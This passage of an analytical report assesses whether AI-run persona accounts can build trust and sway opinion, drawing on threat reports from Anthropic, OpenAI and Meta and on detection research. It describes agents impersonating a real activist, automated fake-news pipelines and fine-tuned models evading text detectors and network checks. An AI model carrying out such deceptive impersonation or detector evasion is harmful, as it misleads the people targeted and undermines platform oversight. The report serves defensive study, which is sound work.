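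| Iranian personas aimed at Americans | 35 | First half of 2026 | Disputed | Disputed | About 79,400 followers |
| Iranian personas aimed at African countries | 34, plus 13 Pages and a Group | Not stated | Made graphics | Ran the personas, posted in activist groups | About 12,800 followers on the Pages and 4,200 on Instagram |
| IntelEye's agents in Israel | About 1,000 | Summer 2026 | Controlled the accounts | Bought the accounts, set up the agents | Little, according to the company |
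| Israeli network of commenting accounts | 1,259 | Not stated | Wrote comments automatically | Ran the main accounts | About 248,000 followers on Instagram |
| Malaysian platform | About 1,000 | Not stated | Wrote software, rewrote news | Chose targets, sold access | No sign of spread to real communities |

Many periods are missing because the companies usually give the date they acted against an operation but seldom say how old its accounts were. The most basic part of the claim, that one persona can last for months, is therefore largely undocumented. A network that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, is a partial exception. The agency created most of its about 250 commenting accounts in June and July 2025, at least four months before Anthropic cut off its access to Claude. Anthropic does not say whether any of those accounts developed a character in that time.

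### An agent in a real activist's place

In the closest case, operators had an agent built on Claude take on a real activist's identity. They had it read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, told it that it was now him, and used it for live political conversations with his contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved. Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, and to its political front.

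The agent also had the memory that a long-lived persona needs. It ran on a shared platform where each workspace kept its own long-term files, so it could keep producing content without a person directing each session. The operation still depended on people. Staff corrected content and passed it to managers, a committee gave approval, and at least four of those involved worked for the movement's media outlets. Anthropic does not say whether anyone checked the agent's private messages before they went out, and it calls the account "AI-assisted", so it is unclear how independently the agent acted in these conversations.

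The operators analysed 51,944 archived messages from the conversations and wrote psychological profiles of dozens of people. If "dozens" means about fifty, that is roughly 1,000 messages per person, far more contact than any member of r/ChangeMyView had with the Zurich team's accounts. But the total presumably includes the contacts' own messages and may include some from before the agent took over.

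The activist had already earned his contacts' trust, and the agent only had to avoid losing it. The case is therefore good evidence that a model can take over an existing relationship for a time, but little evidence about whether it could have built one. Anthropic does not report whether any of the contacts changed their views. The operators used this access to compile profiles and to send an invented breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once, which does not look much like slow persuasion.

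Two other cases of one-to-one deception had aims other than changing opinions. Anthropic describes an operator aligned with the Chinese government who spoke no Arabic but spent several days trying to recruit informants in Syria, using Claude to draft messages in the regional dialect and translate replies as they came in. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely based in Cambodia, in which a chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist before passing each target to staff who used ChatGPT to write their messages. The scammers' records suggest they were dealing with hundreds of people at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

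If those records are roughly right, the clearest cases of models helping to change what people do involve private deception. But humans directed the conversations when money changed hands, as they did in the gangs Gressel and colleagues studied.

### Networks of invented people

Anthropic's first threat report, in 2025, described a commercial service that ran more than 100 personas on X and Facebook for several clients. Claude wrote the posts and used a stored description of each persona's politics to decide when that persona should like, share or comment on a real user's post. No post went viral, but the operators apparently aimed for steady, long-term engagement instead, mostly in support of moderate political positions.

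Of the networks in the table, this service comes closest in design to what the claim describes, with lasting characters, a model that chose their actions and a strategy that put patience ahead of publicity. The evidence that it succeeded is much weaker. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but an interaction can be as minor as liking a stranger's post, so the figure measures how active the service was more than how people responded. Anthropic says it has since found larger and more sophisticated operations.

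One Iranian network that Meta removed targeted Nigeria, South Africa and three other African countries. Its personas posed as researchers, nurses and women's rights advocates and posted in local activists' Facebook groups. This is close to the second link of the chain, passing as a member of a community. However, Meta mentions AI only as a tool for making polished graphics. People seem to have run the personas, as they did at the Internet Research Agency, and Meta does not say how the activists received them.

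The larger networks mostly used their accounts as an audience. Meta removed an Israeli commercial network of 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts, including clusters that existed to comment on the network's main accounts. AI wrote comments that fitted each post, which made the main accounts look popular and helped them reach more people. The commenting accounts didn't need biographies or friends, because they only had to add to the number of commenters. The main accounts had about 248,000 Instagram followers combined.

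Anthropic traced the Malaysian platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it for political campaigns. Claude mainly did engineering work. It helped build dashboards for about 1,000 fake X accounts, and a system that used census and electoral data to sort voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. It also rewrote articles for a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse.

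The platform gave each account a period of ordinary-looking activity before using it, which resembles the early stage of a long-lived persona. But customers could then set how many artificial views a target should receive, a service that requires no conversation or character. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. The dashboards recorded likes and views in the millions for another senior official, but those figures come from the operators' own software, and Anthropic found no sign that the content had reached real communities.

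The number of accounts in an operation is a poor guide to whether they are long-lived personas that build trust and then shift opinion. An operator linked to the United Arab Emirates had about 300 fake influencer accounts, and in hundreds of sessions Claude received a file that included a political mission to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood. The file gave the model a consistent purpose, which is different from giving each account a consistent life story. A surveillance company had prepared about 255 invented accounts to imitate supporters and opponents of the Iranian government, but Anthropic does not think it had used them.

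### Did agents run the Iranian campaign?

The Times article makes the strongest claim about autonomy. Unnamed US officials and security researchers said that Iran, China and two Israeli companies built agents from Chinese open models, which anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of these agents then reportedly opened networks of fake accounts on their own on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, and filled them with posts. The officials described the campaigns as crude, but said they were among the first in which agents running on Chinese models handled every stage.

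The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and spread memes and criticism of the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed them.

An entry in Meta's August report almost certainly describes the same campaign. It lists 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts, run from Iran, that posed as activists, students and graphic designers in places such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They also tagged journalists and politicians and posted anti-Republican material, and about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. But Meta attributes the work to "operators", says that only some of the content was AI-generated, and does not mention agents in this entry.

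Elsewhere in the report, Meta says it has "not yet seen these capabilities deployed extensively at scale" by hostile groups, referring to models that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. This does not rule out experiments as small as 35 accounts.

The Times supports its account with Meta's statement that AI is now part of systems that can produce and distribute content "with minimal human intervention". In Meta's report, the sentence continues "per unit of output", which makes the claim much weaker. An operator who spent an eight-hour day approving 10,000 posts would give each one less than three seconds, but the campaign would still have a full-time supervisor. Meta's example of such a system was also the Israeli commenting network, not the Iranian personas.

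Both versions could be accurate. Meta can see what accounts do on its platforms, but it may not know what software controls them from outside. US intelligence agencies might. Meta also uses the word "operators" for almost every network, so the word alone does not rule out AI agents. On the other hand, Meta described automation in the Israeli case, so it does report automation when it finds it. The officials were anonymous, and the article gives no technical evidence that outsiders could check. The public record shows that an Iranian network of invented Americans gained a large following in a few months, but not that AI agents ran it.

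The Instagram accounts averaged at least 2,500 followers each, but those followers may not have trusted the personas. Meta says that the personas managed meme accounts, so many of the 79,400 followers may have followed a page for its jokes without noticing the invented student or designer behind it.

The evidence of autonomy is better for one of the Israeli campaigns, because the company responsible described it. *NYT*, the Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, quotes Maor Sellek, co-founder of the Tel Aviv company IntelEye, as saying that IntelEye had bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to autonomous agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese open model. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents left comments to increase engagement, with little success.

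IntelEye says this was defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models, while a US official described a campaign that joined discussions of Israel's coming election. The agents posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, which fits a test or an attempt to inflame arguments better than work for a client who wanted him to win or lose. IntelEye has an interest in calling its work harmless and ineffective, but it has less reason to exaggerate how independently the agents acted, so its statement is fairly good evidence on that point.

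Even in this case, agents did not do everything. The company bought its accounts, although the officials said the agents had created them. Neither version includes an agent that remembered its past posts or kept up a single identity, both part of Schroeder and colleagues' definition of a swarm. The Times published its investigation before the election, so it could not report any effect on the vote.

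Anthropic had more direct evidence of automation in Bangladesh, because it could see the requests sent to its model. One man there used a program that had Claude invent news in support of the Awami League, the party ousted in 2024, in batches of 15 headlines and 3 full stories. A second program queued videos for YouTube well in advance. Anthropic counted about 100 batches, totalling at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, and says the operation needed little human oversight once it was running. This is the clearest evidence of autonomy, but the work was far simpler than running a persona, because the operation only published content and didn't have to reply to sceptical readers or remember a friend.

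### Building an audience before changing the subject

The claim assumes that an operator first builds trust and then uses it. Several groups have tried this, mostly with pages and brands rather than individual personas.

Meta removed a network based in France and Spain, probably working for Russian clients, that first ran patriotic advertisements with no political content. Once its pages had followers, the operators added political posts that favoured Russia's interests in France and the Sahel. About 184,200 accounts followed the pages, and the operators spent around $21,400 on advertising. A second network, this one Russian, set up pages months before Hungary's election, had some of them post genuine news, and renamed the pages just before the campaign began. The pages had about 15,200 followers.

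These networks show that people will follow harmless content from an operator who intends to change the subject later. Meta does not report how many followers stayed once the content became political, or whether it persuaded anyone. A page can change its subject more easily than a persona can, since followers of a patriotic page may hardly notice when it starts to discuss foreign policy.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese operators who probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. They used ChatGPT to polish internal reports, one of which set out a plan to create trustworthy Facebook personas with convincing daily lives. The personas would start by posting about lifestyle, current affairs and professional subjects, and gain influence over time.

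This plan closely matches the claim, but OpenAI reports no results for the Facebook personas. The posts it could trace were on X, where accounts posing as Americans blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. OpenAI found no meaningful spread of these posts beyond the operation's own activity. The plan shows that professionals consider slow trust-building worth attempting, but not whether it works.

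An operator can also buy old accounts. Meta found about 575,000 accounts that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan and left mostly dormant, apparently to sell later as established accounts. Meta discussed them as part of fraud, but an influence operation could buy from the same supplier. The accounts would look old but have no relationships, so they would be useful on platforms where people check joining dates, but of little use in small forums where regulars know one another.

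The most convincing sign that people trusted an invented person comes from an operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Russian operators appear to have controlled a research centre in Latin America through a fake persona called Mia Clark. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre recruited local people, who did research for it in good faith and produced much of what it published.

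Working for someone takes more commitment than following an account, although employees may stay for reasons other than trust. OpenAI mostly saw the operators use ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, not to create campaign material. Mia Clark is therefore evidence of what an invented person can achieve with only slight help from a language model.

### Convincing personas, small audiences

The International Burke Institute, a fake think tank run from Russia, drew a small audience despite its elaborate personas, which suggests that a lack of realism is not the main obstacle to drawing an audience. Its invented analysts, journalists and former officials had AI-generated photographs, biographies and research papers, and they appeared in videos speaking to the camera. Meta calls them "full-stack synthetic personas".

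After around $6,400 of advertising, the institute had about 200 followers on Facebook and about 200 on Instagram. That is at least $16 per follower, compared with about 12 cents for the patriotic pages. The institute used invented experts, and *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that real researchers said it had also falsely listed them as affiliates.

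OpenAI's February report contains something close to a natural experiment on the same point. An operator linked to Rybar, a Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six X accounts posted one each. The tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while the one from an account with 827 followers got 57. Because the tweets came from the same prompt, OpenAI concludes that audience size mattered more than the use of AI.

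This partly supports the strategy in the claim. If operators lack distribution, they gain more from months of gathering an audience than from months of improving the text. But the successful account posted to a large public following, and an operator can reach an audience like that by paying an influencer or using a state broadcaster. Anthropic found that the operations with the widest genuine reach did this. One Russian operator used Claude to write scripts for an FM radio station in the Central African Republic that broadcast every day.

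Articles under invented names have also spread further than posts by invented social media users. OpenAI's February report describes "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a Norwegian-trained scholar, whose name appeared on 53 articles, many of them on African news sites. The operation's largest Facebook page had about 3,000 followers. Bot Mutiny reports that Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles under fake names. In these cases, readers mainly trusted the newspaper, and the invented author only had to convince an editor.

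Some operations still needed a lot of labour. A user connected to Chinese law enforcement described a programme that used hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally installed Chinese models. OpenAI looked for traces of the programme's campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. The most popular meme it found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, no video on the one YouTube channel it found had more than four views, and most posts got no response. The operators reported losing almost 200 accounts in the first few days.

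In a smaller campaign about a Russian sect leader arrested in Argentina, instructions sent to a contractor in Pakistan required each fake account to post 20 times a day. The Internet Research Agency had set similar quotas a decade earlier. Posts on the campaign's Facebook pages typically got fewer than ten reactions.

### What the known cases leave out

Most of these operations drew little response from real people, but researchers can only study the ones that were caught, and failed operations tend to be conspicuous. Suppose 20 of 100 operations work, and investigators find 90 per cent of the failures but only 10 per cent of the successes. They will know about 72 failures and 2 successes, so fewer than 3 per cent of the known operations will have worked, compared with 20 per cent of all operations.

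The bias could also run the other way. If success attracts attention, investigators might find 90 per cent of the successes and only half of the failures. In that case 18 of the 58 known operations, or 31 per cent, would have worked. This is more realistic for campaigns that try to go viral, since reporters notice anything that spreads widely. A persona that slowly persuades the members of one forum belongs in the first example, because it has no reason to attract attention. (How platforms found the known networks is the subject of the next section.)

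The companies also interrupt the operations they study. Anthropic often sees an operation while the people behind it are still planning it, and it cut several off before they had built an audience. Low engagement in those cases is weak evidence of what would have happened later. The French agency had already published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and most of those that Anthropic identified got hardly any response. But Anthropic says it stopped this operation, too, before it could build a real audience.

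A developer cannot see how people use an open model on their own computers. When the Chinese user asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, the model refused, but a later status report showed that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The IntelEye case suggests that developers may know least about the most independent agents.

The choice of cases adds another bias. Anthropic says it selected notable and novel examples, so they probably make misuse look more advanced than it usually is. Companies also benefit from showing that their defences work, and OpenAI, whose business depends on data centres, reported in June on a campaign against them.

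Operators' documents are no more reliable as evidence of success. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported on leaked papers from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seems to have used generative AI in operations aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong. According to Lawfare, which discussed the papers with researchers from Vanderbilt University, they describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that builds psychological profiles of people and generates "resilient personas". The papers show an ambition to build trust through personas and shift opinion, but not that anybody befriended one. Such companies also tend to describe their products in promotional language, as the Malaysian platform did when it called itself "military-grade".

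None of these figures measures opinion. People follow accounts that they disagree with or find funny, and some followers are fake. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether the campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question. The company reports support the first claim, since every network that Meta described in August had used generative AI. They contain almost no evidence on the second question, because the companies did not survey the people who had seen the accounts.

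The American midterm elections in November 2026 have so far not settled whether AI-run persona accounts can build trust and then shift opinion. In October, Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported that officials feared AI-planned campaigns but that it was unclear whether any were under way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a case that did not involve personas. A Russia-linked fake video accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the false claims. An operator who can get a falsehood into a chatbot's answers benefits from the trust people already have in the chatbot, without first spending a year building trust in a persona.

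Some researchers think that changing opinions is the wrong measure of whether propaganda works. In Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026), Linvill and Warren, who had earlier classified the Internet Research Agency's accounts, discuss their new study of the Russian campaign Storm-1516. They tracked 11 invented stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. Each story had a telltale word, such as "Cartier", that people had not previously used in posts about Zelenskyy. In the week after a story appeared, it accounted for an average of about 8 per cent of all posts about him on X.

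Linvill argues that changing what people talk about can be as powerful as changing their minds, because politicians may take the conversation for public opinion. This would matter if a group of persona accounts tried to make a view look common. But a count of posts includes those from people who mock or correct a story, as many did with Jenna Abrams's tweet about the Civil War. Storm-1516 also spread its stories through influencers who already had followers, so the 8 per cent doesn't show what an invented person could do after building an audience.

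## Detection, removal and the survival of accounts

An operator who spends months earning trust can lose all of it when a platform removes the account. Detection can therefore be slow and still work if it happens before the persona starts to persuade anyone.

Suppose an account needs six months to earn trust and a platform removes a fixed share of an operator's accounts at the end of each month. The table shows what one surviving account would cost. The last column includes posting by accounts that the platform later removed.

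| Chance of removal each month | Accounts that last six months | Accounts started per survivor | Months of posting per survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 1.4 | 7.2 |
| 10% | 53% | 1.9 | 8.8 |
| 30% | 12% | 8.5 | 25 |

At the Internet Research Agency, one employee ran about ten Twitter accounts, so 25 months of posting from one account would have cost about two and a half months of that employee's wages. A language model makes the same work cheap, but it does not shorten the six months needed to establish a persona. An operator who loses a trusted persona just before an election can replace it in time only with a spare that is already established, and the spare would not have the lost account's friendships.

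The fixed rate is a simplification. During the covert test on r/ChangeMyView, Reddit hid most of the accounts within two weeks, while the rest kept posting for months. That is only one case, but it suggests that an account faces most of its risk early.

Removal also hurts some operations much more than others. Meta reports that Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, suddenly stopped in late January 2026 and returned in March with the same methods. Doppelganger loses little with each account because it mostly buys advertisements and builds no audience, whereas an operation that has spent a year building a persona in one forum loses nearly everything when that account is removed.

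### Text classifiers

A text detector scores each passage, and its user sets the threshold above which a passage counts as AI-written. Lowering the threshold catches more AI-written text but also wrongly flags more text written by people.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages from four models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors. The posts in *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) are the most like those of a persona account, because they are short, informal and about controversial subjects such as abortion and Brexit.

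| Test | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 500 words, from a plain request | Detectors missed 0–1% of AI passages and wrongly flagged 0–4% of human ones |
| Epoch AI | 500 words, imitating a particular author | Detectors missed 10–18% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Product reviews under 50 words | Pangram missed 0–1.5% and GPTZero 1.5–13%, depending on the model; they wrongly flagged 2–3% of human reviews |
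| Dawkins and colleagues | Short posts by the standard GPT-4o | GPTZero was right 94.5% of the time |
| Dawkins and colleagues | Short posts by a privately adapted GPT-4o | GPTZero was right 49% of the time |

Half of the posts in the last two tests were human, so 49 per cent is no better than guessing. No other ready-made detector did much better on that model's posts. A detector that Dawkins and colleagues trained on the adapted model's own output was about 72 per cent accurate, but a platform would rarely have such output to train on. Human readers were right 54 per cent of the time. The researchers did not test Pangram, the best detector in the other two tests, so their results may understate what a platform could achieve today.

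Even when a text detector correctly identifies a post as written by a model, that is only partial evidence that the post's author is invented. Real users use models to translate or tidy their writing, and an employee can write an invented person's posts by hand.

### Account history and behaviour

Platforms can also look at what an account has done. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared this evidence with text on 2,432 hand-labelled Twitter accounts. It used AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector that used only the account's age, follower numbers, profile and username reached an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for one that used only text. Combining the two kinds of evidence raised the AUC only slightly, to 0.981.

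*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined profile details, text-detector scores and the order in which an account posts, reposts and replies. Automated accounts tend to repeat the same sequences. The system was 98.5 and 97.5 per cent accurate on two public collections of bots run by language models.

Those scores probably overstate how well it would do against a careful persona. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) points out that one of the collections, Fox8-23, consists of bots that had openly revealed they were bots. The other collection comes from a simulation. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) adds that many tests compare bots with randomly chosen people, which makes the task too easy. A fairer test would use real people who post as often as the bots do. The same paper warns that detectors often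 fail as bots' personas change.

Account age is a poor signal for finding long-lived personas. It works because most bots are new or neglected, but a persona that has posted for two years is neither. It also looks more like a real member the longer it survives.

Dormant accounts cause a related problem, because they have no behaviour to analyse. Meta identified the dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan partly from signals at registration and from their names, which combined Hindi letters in ways no native speaker would. Both clues came from mass production, so someone who set up a single account by hand would leave neither.

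### Networks and solitary accounts

The strongest evidence against influence operations usually comes from comparing accounts with one another. A network of 100 accounts contains 4,950 pairs, and any pair might share a device, a phrase or a habit of posting at the same time. This kind of comparison isn't possible when an operation runs only one account.

Researchers cannot easily measure how well such comparisons work on a real platform, because nobody has a complete list of the false accounts. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) added campaigns of 5 to 20 invented channels to data from 195 real Telegram channels, so they knew which were false. Detectors that checked for one kind of overlap, such as identical text, found only the campaigns with that overlap. A detector that compared the meaning of posts found every busy campaign, even when half of a campaign's channels posted in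 English and half in Russian.

Quiet campaigns were much harder to find. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious-looking channels would have found at most one campaign channel. To catch 80 per cent of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6 per cent of the real channels, or roughly 32 real channels alongside 8 campaign channels.

That setting also wrongly flagged 27 per cent of the real channels aligned with Iran, 2 per cent of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the eight Israeli ones. The groups are small, but the likely reason for the difference is that channels relaying the same sources resemble one another. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) makes the general point that not all coordinated activity is manipulation.

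Even the quiet campaigns had ten members. This kind of detector would miss a persona that works alone, but that persona could not create a synthetic consensus and, in all but the smallest forums, would get little of the members' attention. An operator who placed one persona in each of a hundred forums would avoid visible coordination, but the personas could still be linked through shared devices. Meta traced a fraud network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages to a disproportionately small number of devices.

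Meta concluded in August 2026 that behavioural detection "remain[s] effective against AI-enabled influence operations". It had found the networks from that half-year through behaviour, technical indicators and links between accounts, which are hard to hide completely however good the writing is. Meta also says it removed a covert operation in Poland and Belarus in late 2025 before the operation could build a real audience.

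The company thinks the next phase of the contest may depend less on the quality of content than on "operational scale and adaptation speed", and that the defenders' advantage is "likely not indefinite".

Meta has better data than any outsider, but it based its judgement on the networks it found, and a policy against coordinated behaviour gives its investigators little reason to look for a solitary persona. Its conclusion and the argument for running a single account patiently could therefore both be right.

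### Reports from other users

Regular members read an account's posts more closely than any platform employee does, and some will report the account. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network. The network had 80 bots trained to spread a message without triggering an automated detector, and 225 human participants, of whom 86 were active. Participants named suspected bots each day and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

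Bots made up 47 per cent of the accounts that received one report and six of the seven that received four. When the researchers gave more weight to participants with better records, the pooled reports were right 67 per cent of the time and identified 51 per cent of the bots. Nobody reported 38 of the 80, and participants did not improve over the five days.

Detectors trained on older collections of bots did no better overall. Of the accounts flagged by the most precise detector, 56 per cent were bots, and it caught 60 per cent of the bots. But people and software mostly caught different bots. After the researchers retrained the software on this network, combining the two worked better than either alone.

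The accuracy figures for human reports appear to be based on the 80 bots and the 86 active participants, so almost half of the accounts were bots. Reports would be right far less often on a platform where bots are rare. Real members also earn no bonus for reporting bots and may not know what to look for. Meta found that people seldom reported fraudulent giveaways or fake charities. They took the giveaways for ordinary junk, and many donors to the charities never learned that they had been cheated. People would seldom report a well-liked persona either, because those who know it best have no complaint.

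### Bans by model providers

Anthropic and OpenAI can see the requests an operator sends to their models, which social platforms cannot see. A provider may therefore recognise an operation before its accounts have posted anything, and one ban can stop every persona that depends on the model. How often this happens is unknown, because the companies report only the operations they caught.

A model provider's ban does not remove the operator's social media accounts. The operator keeps the passwords, the followers and any memory files stored elsewhere, and can continue without the provider's help, as the campaign against Sanae Takaichi did.

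Models that anyone can download, such as the one behind IntelEye's agents, remove even this obstacle, because their developers cannot cut off access. An operator gives up some quality by avoiding the best commercial systems, but probably not enough to matter. Some of the adapted models that defeated ready-made detectors in Dawkins and colleagues' tests were small open models, and Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

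Provider bans are therefore most useful against operators who are careless, poorly equipped or attached to a particular product. A provider that bans an operator can also tell a platform which accounts to examine.

### When most flags are wrong

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when what it looks for is rare. Suppose that models run 0.5 per cent of a platform's accounts, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of real users. The share of its flags that are right is

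(0.005 × 0.95) / (0.005 × 0.95 + 0.995 × 0.01) ≈ 0.32.

If models ran 500 of 100,000 accounts, the detector would catch 475 of them. It would also flag 995 of the 99,500 real users, so about two-thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to real people.

The rate of false flags matters most here. Jabarian and Imas suggest that whoever sets the policy first choose the highest acceptable rate and then adjust the detector to meet it. But at 0.5 per cent, a limit they call stringent, only 49 per cent of flags would be right if the detector still caught 95 per cent of the model-run accounts. For 90 per cent of flags to be right, the detector could flag no more than about one real user in 1,900.

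If a second check had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first's, flagging only the accounts that failed both would catch 451 of the 500 and wrongly flag about 10 real users, so 98 per cent of flags would be right. Two text detectors would not achieve this, because the same unusual writer might confuse both. A text detector followed by a check of the account's devices would come closer. Combining people and software could also help, since they caught different bots in La Gatta and colleagues' experiment.

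Mistakes are most likely and most harmful with old, well-liked accounts. They are likely because many of these accounts date from before capable models existed, and platforms have already removed some of the obvious fakes. If models ran only 0.1 per cent of these accounts, only 9 per cent of the same detector's flags would be correct. Removing a real long-time user destroys friendships built over years and may drive others away, whereas leaving a persona in place for another month may do little harm.

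Let p be the chance that the flag is right, B the benefit of removing a persona and H the harm of removing a real member. Removal is worthwhile only if

p × B > (1 − p) × H.

If the harm is four times the benefit, p has to exceed 80 per cent. A flag that is right 32 per cent of the time, let alone 9 per cent, falls far short of that, but it is a good reason to look more closely. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* likewise recommends sending uncertain cases to human reviewers. This is difficult because, at the rates above, a platform with 100 million accounts would have nearly 1.5 million flags to review.

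A persona that succeeds may be even harder to tell apart from the people around it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a simulated Telegram in which models played all the ordinary channels, and some of those channels began to repeat the campaign's claims. In one set of runs, the detector wrongly flagged roughly 65 ordinary channels, 11 of which had begun repeating the claims. A moderator who removed every account that argued like the persona would also remove the members it had persuaded.

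The same simulation suggests that detection could become harder as real people rely more on AI. The model-written channels resembled one another about 40 times as closely as real channels did, and no detector could reliably pick out the campaigns among them.

### Proof of personhood and location labels

Because machines are so hard to recognise, some researchers and companies would rather have people prove they are human. In a typical proof-of-personhood scheme, an organisation checks someone once, perhaps with a passport or an eye scan, and issues a digital credential. The person's device can then use cryptography to show a platform that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is. It can also produce a different code for each platform, which lets a site refuse a second account from the same person but makes it hard for two sites to link their records.

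A limit of one account per person would seriously hinder a network. An operator who wanted a hundred personas would need a hundred people willing to lend their credentials, which would bring back some of the wages and the risk of leaks that language models had removed. Personhood schemes share the main weakness of network detection, which is that they would do little against a single persona. The operator is a human being and can pass the check honestly before letting a model write the posts.

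Platforms have so far been cautious about requiring users to prove they are human. In May 2025, soon after the r/ChangeMyView experiment became public, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company would use outside services to check this. He added that Reddit did not want to know users' names.

X has tried a less intrusive measure, a label that shows where an account is based. Day, Jezierska and Woodgate report in *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) that these labels placed several popular accounts outside the United States, though the accounts had American-sounding names and posted constantly about American politics. Such a label can expose a foreign operator who poses as a local but not a domestic operator, and it may cast suspicion on a real citizen who lives or travels abroad.

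All of these checks reduce honest users' privacy. Many people join forums under invented names so that they can discuss abuse, illness, sexuality or a repressive government, and some would leave rather than show anyone a passport, even if cryptography were meant to protect their identity. People without documents could not join at all. Even a label showing a user's country could endanger an exile. Iris scans carry a further risk because people can't easily change their irises as they can a stolen password. In 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered World, which issues credentials after scanning irises, to stop collecting such data there temporarily.

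A platform could limit the damage by asking for proof only from suspicious accounts. But if it relied on the detector in the example above, two-thirds of the accounts it asked would belong to real people, and some of them would refuse.

### Disclosure law

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. These transparency duties began to apply in August 2026, with extra time for some systems already on the market.

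Separately, anyone who uses an AI system to publish text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Whether a forum comment counts as such a text is debatable. An operation whose staff approve each post might claim the exception, but it would then have to name someone as responsible, which a covert operation would want to avoid.

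California has had a narrower law since 2019. It forbids using an undisclosed bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, not the work of a person. An account run entirely by an AI agent would fit that definition, but an account where an employee chose from posts drafted by a model might not.

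Neither law is likely to deter a foreign intelligence service, which already breaks the platforms' rules and has no reason to label its accounts. Commercial firms, such as the French advertising agency and the Israeli companies behind some of the exposed networks, are easier to penalise because they have offices, clients and bank accounts. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

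Disclosure would reveal that the person behind an account is invented, but it would not necessarily stop the account from persuading people, since they still change their minds when they know they are talking to an AI. The notice that halved the effect in Orchinik and Rand's study also warned readers about the motive, and neither law requires an account to give that warning.

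## Measurements that would show gradual steering

Removing or labeling an account doesn't show whether it changed anyone's mind. Most of the evidence on real operations consists of numbers that platforms already display, such as followers, likes and views. To find out whether a persona account can steer a community, researchers would have to choose their measurements before it starts posting or, after the account is removed, reconstruct what happened.

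### A measure for each link

| Link | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps one identity | Contradictions per 1,000 posts | Real members' contradictions, counted the same way |
| Passes as a member | Share of members who judge the account human | Share who judge real members human |
| Earns trust | Trust ratings and weight given to its advice, month by month | The same scores for a newcomer |
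| Changes individual minds | Change in opinion, at once and months later | A control group |
| Moves the community | Change in opinion among members who never spoke to the account | Members of similar communities without such an account |
| Survives | Share of accounts still active after each month | Every account started, including those removed in the first week |

The comparisons are needed because real people also contradict themselves, readers mistake some of them for bots, and opinions change for reasons unrelated to any account.

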